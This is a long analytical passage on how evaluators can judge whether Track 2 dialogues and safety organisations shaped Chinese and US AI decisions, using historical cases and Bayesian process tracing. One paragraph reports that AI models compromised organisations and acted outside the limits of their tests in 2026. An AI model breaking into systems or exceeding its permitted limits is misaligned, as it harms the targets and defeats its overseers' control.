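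The foreign contacts in Sheehan's account could have made an even bigger difference. By telling the Chinese side that it would not be considered without an institute, they gave Chinese advocates an argument that even officials who cared little about extinction would take seriously. Sheehan does not name these contacts, so they could have been diplomats, scholars or staff of an independent group. They may also have been passing on a condition that Chinese officials would have heard from the American government anyway.

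Tegmark's claim is easier to date but not much stronger. His comments prompted Chinese experts to discuss an institute in public, but Zeng announced his network the same month, so the idea did not depend on Tegmark.

Outside researchers can be ruled out more confidently as the source of the network design. Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, published in October 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, was a guide to existing Chinese bodies that did work similar to an AI safety institute's. It covered BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab, which both joined CnAISDA four months later. But Zeng's slide had already appeared in September, and both were obvious members anyway.

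Concordia AI is not a member of CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues mention it for convening safety discussions in China and for Kwan Yee Ng's work on the International AI Safety Report, but they do not credit it with any part in the decision to found the association. Concordia may have helped some of the founders refine their views or meet their foreign counterparts. That would have contributed to the community that produced CnAISDA, but an evaluator would need much more evidence to conclude that Concordia influenced the founding.

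The most useful record would be a proposal that an organisation sent to one of the founders before September 2024. It should recommend a network instead of a single institute, and preferably include something unusual, such as a place for CCID. An early draft of the founding document with an outsider's comments on the early warning thresholds would support a narrower claim. A researcher would also need testimony to link either document to the government's decision. This could come from the NDRC or from a body that lost the competition, since a losing bidder would have little reason to exaggerate the winners' skill.

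Some of the evidence may be outside China. American and British officials must have discussed whether to invite China to the network, and their emails could show who told the Chinese side about the condition and when. Outsiders can request these emails under both countries' freedom of information laws, although officials can withhold material that would damage foreign relations. If the emails showed that an independent group had suggested the condition before any government adopted it, that group would have a better claim to have influenced CnAISDA's founding than most of the people who spoke at its launch.

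## Can unofficial dialogues be credited with official decisions?

People who join unofficial (Track 2) talks between China and the United States usually hope their governments will use the results. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), says that statements from Track 2 dialogues "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". Its examples are the IDAIS statements that Chinese and Western scientists signed at Ditchley in England in October 2023 and in Beijing in March 2024.

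The ITU supports this claim with one footnote, to Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues' *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). They compared 44 American and Chinese documents to find subjects on which the two countries might agree. They deliberately left out international declarations, so their comparison could not show whether a dialogue had affected one. In a background paragraph they wrote that Track 2 diplomacy had "further advanced" official cooperation, and mentioned IDAIS and former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger's 2023 talks with Xi Jinping, but they did not trace any official decision to either. The ITU in effect presented this passing remark as a finding, although Siddiqui also worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS.

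The wording of the statements is also weak evidence that the dialogues influenced governments. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes them alongside the Bletchley declaration, which China and the United States both signed in November 2023. The closest match is a warning about misuse and loss of control in the IDAIS statement of March 2024, four months after the governments had made a similar one. The Ditchley statement came less than two weeks before the declaration, when diplomats had probably settled most of the text. The Ditchley statement's most distinctive demand was that leading developers spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and the declaration contains nothing like it.

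The ITU could still be right about other negotiations. Two decisions by the American and Chinese governments are a better test, because people involved have since described how the decisions came about.

### One sentence about nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed for the first time the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The unofficial dialogue with the best claim to some credit is one on AI and national security run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and CISS, the security studies centre at Tsinghua University.

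The dialogue began in October 2019. Xiao and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that it was initiated by Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general. Participants described their methods in Brookings' 2025 public discussion, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. Each side wrote memos on how military AI could fail, partly so that neither would rush out unsafe systems because it believed the other did not understand the risks. They also worked through imaginary crises, including one that combined AI with nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of these exercises, made sure nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Later, the Americans and Chinese played on mixed teams.

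The two sides also spent years on a glossary of 25 agreed terms, which they published in August 2024, three months before the Lima statement.

At the Brookings event, Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said that the participants had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions and were proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle. He did not quite claim that the participants' agreement had led to the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation paid for the dialogue, was less careful and traced the presidents' agreement to the glossary.

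Forrest's version doesn't fit the dates. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. By his account, the governments were already negotiating well before the glossary came out. Terms the experts had agreed on privately might still have helped, but publishing them cannot have started the process.

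The order of events is also weak evidence that the dialogue as a whole had influence. The dialogue had 11 rounds in a little over five years, about one every six months, so almost any agreement on AI that the two governments reached in that time would have followed a recent round, whether or not the dialogue contributed to it.

The content does overlap, but the American position has an obvious official source. In October 2022 the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. Kahl, who was then the Pentagon's head of policy, joined the dialogue after leaving government, so the principle may have come into the dialogue from the American government.

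China's position is more interesting because it seems to have changed late. In September 2024, China declined to endorse a document on military AI from a summit in Seoul, which included human control over nuclear weapons. It accepted the principle in Lima two months later. China may have disliked other parts of the Seoul document, or preferred to make the commitment directly to the United States. In any case, the dialogue had been running for almost five years when China declined, so it can't easily explain the timing of the change.

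In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), reporters asked Sullivan about this on the day. He said he could not speak to Beijing's decision-making, only that the two sides had not had the agreement at their summit in Woodside, California, a year earlier, and had it now. In his later essay, he recalled that Beijing was wary of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreeing would put some distance between China and Russia. He called Track 2 talks valuable but no substitute for official ones, and did not connect them with the statement.

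Even the official talks are hard to credit with official decisions. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, credited the Lima statement to the two governments' meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. But Sullivan thought that meeting produced no significant results. The Carnegie Endowment explained that the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese had brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

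Kissinger may also deserve some credit for the official talks on AI. He met Xi in July 2023, four months before Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to hold them, and few people outside government could put an argument to Xi in person. But Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that American officials had pushed hard to get AI onto the leaders' agenda. Beijing was unenthusiastic at first, and later saw little downside in discussing it. Kissinger may have helped to make Beijing more receptive, or his visit may have coincided with a change already under way.

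The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue could have influenced the agreement indirectly. A Chinese official who suspected that the American proposal was a trap might have asked someone with years of experience in these exercises what the Americans meant. A reassuring answer, perhaps in an internal report, could have made the proposal easier to accept. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that nearly everyone in the exercises stressed the need to keep a human in the loop. But nobody has publicly described such a consultation, and Sullivan's account explains the agreement without one. The dialogue probably deserves some credit for preparing people to discuss the subject, but very little for the statement itself.

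### The talks and incident channel of 2026

The second decision came in two steps. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the governments agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced the dialogue formally, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". (Trump dislikes the usual term.)

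Several groups had suggested something like the incident channel before or during that month:

| Date | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | IDAIS scientists, meeting in Venice | Call for agreements between national AI safety authorities, including on incident reporting |
| 12 May 2026 | Xiao Qian of CISS | "Communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents" |
| 14 May 2026 | Cai Cuihong of Fudan University | Incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning |
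| **20 September** | **Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent** | **Says the US has proposed a notification mechanism to China** |
| 23 September | Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, at the UN Security Council | A global alert system; fast, shared incident reporting |
| **25–26 September** | **Both governments** | **Announce the channel** |

Xiao's proposal is the closest in wording, and she is one of the main figures in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. But Cai, at another university, made a similar suggestion two days later, so the idea was probably common among Chinese specialists by then. It was not new in diplomacy either, since Washington and Moscow set up their crisis hotline in 1963. The IDAIS scientists wanted something more demanding, in which safety authorities would also register models and agree in advance on what to do in an emergency. The governments have so far announced only a line of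 communication.

According to *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026), the United States proposed the incident channel, so China's decision was to accept it. An unofficial group could have influenced that decision by making Chinese officials comfortable with the idea, or by persuading Bessent to raise it. Xiao's article might be a result of the first kind of influence. It might equally show that she already knew officials were open to the idea, since scholars in her position seldom recommend something they expect the government to reject.

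The officials who handled the matter were not the obvious audience for security experts. Bessent raised it with Vice Premier He Lifeng during trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xin found that foreign policy think tanks' access is divided between ministries. If the same is true for AI experts, many of those who had discussed AI incidents with Americans for years were not close to the people who negotiated the channel. No published account of either unofficial dialogue names a participant who also took part in those negotiations.

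Events are a stronger explanation than any meeting. Gewirtz connected the Trump administration's new interest in AI safety to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that concern rose in both capitals after the model's release in April. AI systems then carried out break-ins over the summer. Besides the cases already mentioned, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its models had compromised three organisations in July, and that Google's Gemini had also acted outside the limits of its tests. A government that had just seen these incidents would not need scientists to persuade it that countries should warn each other about them.

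Sheehan follows these exchanges closely, and in May he told ChinaTalk that he had very low expectations of a hotline. The governments announced one four months later. If experts had been preparing both sides for it, he would probably have been more hopeful. His low expectations are easier to explain if the summer's incidents changed the governments' minds.

The announcement also shows how easily observers can wrongly infer influence. Xi said in Washington that AI should always be "under human control", and Roytburg thought this echoed the previous day's Security Council speeches. One of the speakers was Yoshua Bengio, who has signed several IDAIS statements. But the phrase was an official formula that Xi had been using for three years, and someone who knew only that week's news could have credited Bengio with it.

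Officials have credited other officials. At a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, on 10 November, Bessent said that Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The National Committee had been running unofficial talks itself, and its *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of the eighth round of one such series. The gala was therefore a good place to thank Track 2 participants, but a cabinet member is likely to credit the president in almost any speech, so Bessent's choice is weak evidence of where the idea came from.

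Dialogues are also designed to let officials take ideas without acknowledging them. R. David Edelman, an American participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that experts can explore possible agreements while governments keep "total deniability". He hoped only that such talks gave officials better ideas than they would otherwise have had. His colleague Ryan Hass thought the 2024 Geneva meeting had failed because each side arrived with a different agenda. Unofficial contacts could help to prevent that by finding out what the other side wants to discuss, which would be useful even if none of the experts' proposals became policy.

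It is also too early to know how much there is to claim credit for. On the day of Bessent's speech, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical-level conversations with China but that there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

### Soviet scientists and the arms race

Historians have had more time to study older cases. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista studied contacts between Soviet and Western scientists during the Cold War, many of them through the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. He concluded that these contacts had affected Soviet policy on missile defence and nuclear testing.

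The American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued at a Pugwash meeting in India in early 1964 that missile defences would make the arms race worse, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Their Soviet colleagues were sceptical, as was the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, when American leaders made the same case in 1967. But in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. Evangelista traced how the argument reached Soviet leaders through Soviet scientists who had come to accept it and had the standing to repeat it. The scientists were not the only possible cause, since American officials had also made the argument and the Soviet Union had trouble building a defence that worked.

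The evidence on nuclear testing is more direct. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and held off for a year and a half, although the United States refused to join. Soviet leaders had for decades treated foreign inspection as a cover for spying, but in July 1986 American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan to show that outsiders could verify a ban. The seismologists worked with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, made the arrangement possible.

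Contemporaries could see that the foreigners were at the test site and knew which organisation had sent them, but they could not see the argument in Moscow. That became clearer after the Soviet Union collapsed, when participants published memoirs and gave interviews and some party documents became available. Even then, it was hard to separate the scientists' influence from Gorbachev's own wishes, because he wanted to slow the arms race and chose advisers who agreed with him.

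Evangelista also concluded more generally that outsiders find it hard to reach the leaders of a centralised state, but that a leader they persuade can act quickly because opponents have few ways to interfere. As Soviet politics opened up in the late 1980s, the scientists' opponents also gained more say. A dialogue with Chinese experts may therefore do nothing for years and then matter a great deal if one of them becomes a trusted adviser. This possibility makes a long period without results less discouraging, but organisers could also use it to excuse a lack of results indefinitely.

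### Chinese experts and the nuclear test ban

China had few arms control specialists when it joined the disarmament talks in Geneva in 1980. Over the next two decades it built a community of them in the foreign ministry, the armed forces and the nuclear weapons laboratories. Many learned the subject partly through foreign meetings and training. Alastair Iain Johnston examined how this contact affected Chinese policy in *Social States* (2008).

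His best-known example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in September 1996. By then China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would leave China with much less experience of weapons design than the United States. Johnston found that other countries had neither threatened China nor given it enough in return to explain the decision. In his view, Chinese leaders signed largely because they did not want China to be seen as having wrecked the treaty.

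Johnston distinguished this kind of social pressure from persuasion, in which people change their minds about what is right or useful. Chinese specialists who knew their foreign counterparts could tell Beijing how bad a refusal would look, even if nobody had convinced them that the ban was good for China. An organiser who looked only for changed minds would miss this influence. But most of the pressure came from governments and the negotiations, so unofficial meetings deserve credit for only part of it.

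Because no Chinese archive settled the question, Johnston relied on interviews with people in the arms control community, changes in China's negotiating positions and the weakness of other explanations. In an earlier article, *Learning versus Adaptation* (1996), he had seen more tactical adjustment than real change of belief in Chinese arms control policy. A well-informed observer in 1996 could have watched China drop its objections one by one and talked to some of the same specialists, and still found it difficult to tell whether those specialists cared about their country's image or were presenting a decision made for other reasons in a way that foreigners would like.

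### Economists on the Yangtze

The strongest older case concerns China's economic reforms. In September 1985, Chinese officials and economists spent about a week on a river cruise ship, the *Bashan*, with foreign economists whom the World Bank had helped bring together. Julian Gewirtz, who later worked on the AI talks, reconstructed the meeting in *Unlikely Partners* (2017).

János Kornai, a Hungarian who had studied the failures of socialist planning, told the group that governments could coordinate an economy in several ways. He recommended that China let markets guide companies while the state managed overall conditions such as demand and credit. James Tobin, an American Nobel laureate, explained how a government could manage those conditions, and advised the Chinese to cool their overheating economy. The Chinese participants reported to the leadership. Two years later, a party congress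 adopted the formula that "the state regulates the market, and the market guides enterprises".

Gewirtz's case does not depend on the formula's resemblance to Kornai's recommendation. He showed that the premier, Zhao Ziyang, took an interest in the visitors, that reformers such as Wu Jinglian used foreign ideas in their own proposals, and that they chose ideas that suited arguments they were already having at home. The Chinese decided how to use the concepts and authority that the foreigners supplied.

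People at the time knew about the conference, and its papers came out in Chinese within a few years. After 1989, when the party removed Zhao over the Tiananmen protests, it became harder to trace how ideas from the ship had reached the leadership. Official historians then wrote little about him and preferred to present the reforms as the party's own achievement. Zhao secretly recorded his memories while under house arrest, and they were published abroad in 2009, after his death. A large collection of his internal papers was published in Hong Kong in 2016.

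Historians still disagree about what the foreign advice achieved. In *How China Escaped Shock Therapy* (2021), Isabella Weber argued that China succeeded largely because it rejected the rapid freeing of prices that several foreign economists and their Chinese allies favoured. She gave more credit to Chinese researchers who had studied reforms in the countryside. In her account, the foreign economists did have influence, but partly by strengthening a programme that China's leaders considered and then abandoned. Good records can establish that officials listened to advice without establishing whether it changed the final policy.

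Gewirtz knew better than almost anyone how foreign advice can be left out of Chinese official history. When he explained to ChinaTalk how AI had reached the leaders' agenda, he talked about American officials and did not mention unofficial dialogues. The conversation was short, and officials naturally remember their own efforts. His omission is still slight evidence against the dialogues' influence, because he was well placed to recognise it if he had seen it.

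### What the successes leave out

Some of these cases took decades to become clear:

| Decision | What contemporaries could see | What came later | Years until the main study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence treaty, 1972 | That the scientists had met | Interviews and memoirs | 27 |
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, 1985 | American scientists at the test site (from 1986) | Accounts of the debate in Moscow | 14 |
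| China's signing of the test ban, 1996 | China's shifting position in the talks | Interviews with Chinese specialists | 12 |
| Chinese market reforms, from 1985 | The Bashan meeting and its papers | Memoirs, interviews and internal documents | 32 |

An evaluator who demanded proof in the year of each decision would have given the scientists and economists too little credit. That is a good reason not to dismiss the AI dialogues just because no official has thanked them. But it doesn't follow that they will turn out to have mattered as much. Evangelista, Johnston and Gewirtz chose these subjects because policy had changed and foreigners had been involved, and few people write books about meetings that led to no change.

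This selection can have a very large effect. Suppose that 200 series of unofficial talks took place and 10 of them changed a policy. Suppose also that historians wrote about 6 of those 10 and only 2 of the other 190. Someone who read all eight accounts would find influence in 75% of them, although the true rate was 5%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

A fairer picture would include every meeting. By the end of 2025, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, the National Committee's digital economy series and IDAIS had held at least 23 meetings between them. The two governments had by then made one substantive joint statement about the security risks of AI, the sentence on nuclear weapons. This comparison is too crude to measure success, since a dialogue can also affect what one government does alone or help prevent a misunderstanding. But it does make it harder to assume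 that any particular meeting changed policy.

The successful cases also had advantages that many AI dialogues lack. Velikhov advised Gorbachev personally, and Zhao's own staff helped to organise the Bashan conference. Both leaders were looking for new ideas. For an AI dialogue, it would be more useful to know whether a Chinese participant briefs someone who is about to make a decision than how famous the foreign guests are.

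More evidence about the Lima statement may appear fairly soon. American law lets people request Biden's presidential records from January 2030, although the government can withhold classified papers and confidential advice for longer. Those records might show who first suggested the sentence on nuclear weapons and whether anyone in the White House was reading the dialogue's papers. They are much less likely to show why Beijing accepted it. China's foreign ministry opened part of its archive to researchers in 2004 but withdrew most of it about a decade later, and the files it opened went no later than 1965.

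## How can several weak signs be combined into a judgement?

An evaluator of an AI safety organisation in China often has several weak pieces of evidence and no strong one. Together they can support a firmer judgement than any one alone, as long as they are independent and the evaluator did not choose them because they favoured the organisation. To combine them, the evaluator converts the starting belief into odds, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, and converts the result back into a probability.

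### Twenty organisations and one idea

The numbers in this example are invented. Twenty organisations urge a Chinese standards committee to require loss-of-control tests for AI agents, and the committee does so. At most one of them was decisive, meaning that the requirement would not have appeared without it. An evaluator who knows nothing else could give each organisation a 5% chance of having been decisive, which is odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053.

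One of the twenty has three signs in its favour. The standard uses a term that the organisation also uses, the committee invited it to speak, and the published draft lists it as a contributor.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.053 | 5% |
| Shared term | 1.5 | 0.079 | 7% |
| Invitation | 2 | 0.16 | 14% |
| Named as a contributor | 4 | 0.63 | 39% |

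The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so for the last row it is 0.63 / 1.63, or about 0.39. That is nearly eight times the starting probability that the organisation was decisive, but it is still below one half, so the organisation probably wasn't decisive.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Starting each of the twenty organisations at 5% assumes that one of them was decisive, because the chances add up to 100%. If there was an even chance that the committee would have acted without any of them, each should start at 2.5%, and the same evidence would raise this organisation's chance to only about 24%.

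The evaluator also has to check the other nineteen, which someone hired by the organisation to assess its own work might never do. If three of them had the same three signs, and the evidence on the remaining sixteen was neutral, each of the four would have about a 19% chance instead of 39%.

### When two signs have one cause

Multiplying the ratios assumes that each sign adds new information. Suppose a minister's speech had made loss of control a fashionable subject, and the committee then adopted the term and looked for people to speak about it. The speech would have produced both the shared term and the invitation whether or not the organisation was decisive, so once the evaluator knows about the invitation, the shared term adds nothing. The two signs together then have a ratio of 2 instead of 3. The odds become 0.053 × 2 × 4 = 0.42, and the probability falls from 39% to about 30%.

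*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) gives the general rule that the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence has to take account of the evidence already counted. The order in which the evidence is counted doesn't change the combined ratio. An evaluator who began with the shared term, at 1.5, would give the invitation a ratio of only 1.33, and the two would still multiply to 2.

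One example of a hidden connection is an informant who tells a researcher the same story that a newspaper printed seven months earlier. The interview cannot have influenced the article, but the informant may have read it. The same could easily happen in Chinese AI policy, because few people write about it in English. If a scholar credits an organisation with a change in a standard, and the organisation's newsletter had already made that claim, the scholar may be repeating the newsletter, so the evaluator may not have two independent signs.

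The organisation's public silence about its role would lower the probability only from about 30% to 29%, given the ratio of about 0.95 suggested earlier for China.

### Hoops, smoking guns and straws in the wind

Researchers who use process tracing often sort evidence by what it can prove. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests. A claim that fails a *hoop* test is rejected, but passing does not confirm it. Passing a *smoking-gun* test confirms a claim, while failing one only weakens it. A *straw-in-the-wind* test makes a claim slightly more or less plausible. Passing a *doubly decisive* test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, notes that doubly decisive evidence is rarely available.

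Most of the public evidence about influence on Chinese AI policy consists of straws in the wind:

| Test | Evidence about an organisation's influence |
|---|---|
| Hoop | It acted before officials had settled the matter; its idea could have reached them by some route |
| Straw in the wind | A common term in an official text; a speaking invitation; an open-call committee seat; public silence |
| Between a straw and a smoking gun | A named contribution to a draft; a rare term that the organisation used first |
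| Smoking gun | A copied mistake or odd definition found nowhere else; a drafter's dated message crediting the organisation with a clause |
| Doubly decisive | A full drafting record showing who proposed the clause and that nobody else would have |

Hoop tests are the most useful of these to outsiders, because they often need only dates. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab's joint framework fails a hoop test as a source for TC260's first warning about loss of control, because the warning came out ten months before the framework. A hoop test shouldn't require a meeting with officials, however, since Palisade probably influenced the 2026 framework without one. It also shouldn't require a visible match between texts if the organisation says it stopped officials from deleting something.

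Fairfield and Charman think the categories are unnecessary because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. They consider one textbook example of a smoking gun too weak for the name, because its likelihood ratio is only 4, the same as that of the named contribution in the example above. They prefer to measure evidence in decibels, with every 10 decibels multiplying the odds by ten. They suggest about 30 decibels, a likelihood ratio of 1,000, for decisive evidence. The three signs in the example total about 9 decibels after the correction for a shared cause.

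They also insist on comparing a claim with specific rival explanations, not just with its denial. A suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other possible culprit is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. Similarly, a passage that resembles an organisation's report is good evidence of influence if the only alternative is coincidence, but hardly evidence at all if the drafters and the organisation might both have read the same scientific paper.

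Evaluators disagree about whether to use numbers. Aston and Wadeson (2023), in *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice*, compared three types of process tracing in development projects and favoured tests and scoring guides over formal calculation. Fairfield and Charman themselves warn that the figures are partly arbitrary. But numbers can show where two evaluators disagree. If a sceptic accepted everything in the example but lowered the ratio for the named contribution from 4 to 1.5, the result would fall from 30% to 14%. They would then know to find out what contributors to that draft did.

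### A World Bank case with missing witnesses

The World Bank's evaluation unit faced some of the same obstacles when it examined whether the bank's advice had changed policy in a middle-income country that was sensitive about outside intervention. Beach and Raimondo (2025), in *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation*, describe the case without naming the country. The evaluators could not interview the national officials involved, and a domestic think tank that had worked with the bank sent only a short, vague written statement.

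The evaluators relied heavily on documents instead. They used the think tank's earlier publications as a baseline. Many ideas missing from those publications later appeared in early drafts of the bank's report and then in the think tank's own report. The government's final reform document also resembled the bank's report, and the evaluators checked other reports for the same ideas. The country's head of state had cited the bank in an official speech. The evaluators were rather sceptical at first, but concluded that the bank's work had "very probably" had an effect.

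This is a good model for combining evidence, especially in its use of earlier documents to test whether an idea was new. However, the evaluators belonged to the World Bank, most of their interviews were with its staff, and they had chosen the case as a likely success. They also had the adviser's internal drafts and a leader willing to credit a foreign institution in public, both of which an outsider studying Chinese AI policy would probably lack.

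Beach and Raimondo generally advise against printing probabilities in a final report, and offer verbal equivalents. On their scale, 40% is "somewhat less than even chance" and 30% is "probably not". Correcting for the shared cause in the example would therefore change the published judgement.

### How weak evidence comes to look strong

One event can produce several signs of influence. A forum in Shanghai might lead to an invitation, a photograph with an official, a newspaper report and a paragraph in an annual review. If an evaluator gave each of these a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and multiplied them, a 5% probability that the organisation has influence would rise to 21%. Treating them as one sign, because they all come from the same forum, would raise it to about 7%.

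Choosing matches after the text appears is a less obvious mistake. Suppose an organisation has made 100 recommendations, and each has an independent 2% chance of matching something in a new framework by coincidence. The chance of at least one match is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Even if influence guaranteed a match, finding one would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.87, or about 1.15. The same match would be much stronger evidence if the organisation had picked out that recommendation beforehand.

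Evaluators also tend to forget the ideas that went nowhere. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compared two American campaigns that used similar methods over many years. The campaign for health care reform succeeded in 2010, while the campaign to cap carbon emissions using tradable permits never got a bill to the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck. Someone who studied only the health campaign could easily have concluded that its methods worked.

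An organisation's success rate should be compared with the rate at which officials adopt similar ideas that nobody promotes. If an organisation promoted 40 ideas and officials adopted two, its success rate is 5%. If officials also adopt 5% of comparable ideas that nobody promotes, two of the 40 would probably have been adopted anyway.

Finally, several organisations can share influence over one policy. Teles and Schmitt argue that no successful advocacy is the work of a single organisation, although many groups will claim to have been decisive. The example's assumption that at most one organisation was decisive keeps the arithmetic simple but may be false. If one group persuaded the committee's chair, another supplied a workable test, and the requirement needed both, each was decisive. Their probabilities of being decisive could add up to more than 100%, and a funder who gave either group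 all the credit would be wrong.

In 2019, Collier added a note to his article, recommending later work on explanations that can be true together. Fairfield and Charman's solution is to divide the possibilities more finely, for example into "mainly the organisation", "both, but mostly events" and "mainly events". This is more realistic, but evaluators then have to decide what "mostly" means. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) discusses whether one cause can be more of a cause than another, which philosophers have not settled.

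### Contribution analysis

Contribution analysis is a method for judging whether a programme helped to produce a result alongside other causes. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, introduced it in 1999 to learn more from the performance data that programmes already collected, and later extended it to complex programmes where experiments are impractical.

Kane, Levine and colleagues apply the method to American advocacy in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*. In the earlier invented example of the engineer drafting a standard, an evaluator would first write down how the briefing was expected to lead to the warning, along with rival explanations such as an order from a superior. The evaluator would then gather the existing evidence, set out the case for a contribution and the objections to it, look for more evidence where the case was weakest, and revise the case.

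TASO's *Contribution analysis*, a guide from a British education research centre, lists four conditions for a causal claim. The programme must have a reasoned account of how it should work, and it must have carried out its activities. Evidence must confirm that the expected chain of results occurred, and the evaluator must have assessed other influences. Public evidence about the engineer would probably satisfy the first two conditions, since the briefing was a sensible way to change the text and it took place. It would be much harder to confirm that the engineer changed his mind, or that his superior had not already asked for the warning.

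*Philanthropic Foundations and Institutional Change under Rigid Authoritarianism* examines the Ford Foundation's grants in Chinese family planning from 1991 to 2005 and finds that the foundation encouraged China to take up the Western idea of "reproductive health". The foundation paid leading researchers to study neglected questions about rural women, supported local experiments with officials on the edges of the state, and gradually gained access to central policymakers. A claim about specific routes of influence like these is easier to check than a general claim to have influenced Beijing, and it can be true even if the foundation wasn't the only cause.

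The method's main weakness for judging influence is that something can count as a contribution without having made a difference. Mayne wrote that the method does not rely on comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis* (Palenberg, 2023) describes how Mayne drew on a philosophical idea of a cause as a necessary part of a combination that was enough to produce the result, even though other combinations could have produced it too. For example, a briefing, a sympathetic engineer and a summer of AI incidents might together have put a warning into a standard. If a second organisation would have given the same briefing a week later, the first organisation still contributed, but it had influence only if giving the briefing a week earlier mattered.

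Dybdal, Nielsen and Lemire (2011), in *Contribution Analysis Applied*, saw much merit in contribution analysis but found few published studies that had used it systematically. They describe a "minimalist" version in which an evaluator may claim a contribution if the theory is plausible and the programme delivered what it planned. An evaluator could then claim that an advocacy organisation contributed because it held its briefings, which treats access as influence. They also warn that theories in this family of methods are often too simple and based on practitioners' own assumptions.

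Other reviews have raised similar concerns. *Contribution Analysis* (Budhwani and McDavid, 2017) identified difficulties in applying the method and suggested ways to make it more rigorous. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) still recommended developing quality standards. Contribution analysis is therefore a good way to organise a history with many causes, but a funder who wants to know whether its grant changed anything still has to ask what would have happened without it.

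### Better evidence without exposing anyone

An organisation that cannot safely publish its proposals in advance could record specific predictions before a draft policy appears. It would write down the wording it had proposed, the document it expected to contain that wording and the date. It could deposit this record with a university or law firm, or publish only a digital fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the file. If the organisation added random text to the file before computing the code, nobody could work out the contents from the code, but any later change to the file would produce a different one.

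A forecaster with no contact with the organisation could estimate how likely the wording was without its influence. If that estimate were 5%, and the chance with the organisation's influence were 40%, a match would have a likelihood ratio of 8, the same as all three signs in the earlier example combined after the correction for a shared cause. The organisation would have to reveal every prediction it had lodged. Otherwise it could lodge a hundred and show only the successes. It would also have to lodge them before it saw any draft, because a member of TC260's working group could predict the text by reading the draft.

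An accurate prediction can also endanger people. If it closely matched an unpublished draft, Chinese investigators might suspect that someone had leaked a work secret, even if the organisation had only guessed well. The organisation should therefore lodge only proposals that it wrote itself, and nothing that a contact told it about the drafting. It may also need to wait years before revealing a match, and to leave some matches out of public reports.

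A trusted third party could check other evidence in confidence. The reviewer might read the organisation's briefing papers and dated notes, then publish only a verdict such as "probably contributed". This would catch invented meetings and false dates, but would reveal much less about what happened inside a ministry. The public would also have to trust a reviewer whom the organisation or its funder probably paid, so the reviewer should commit in advance to publishing unfavourable verdicts too.

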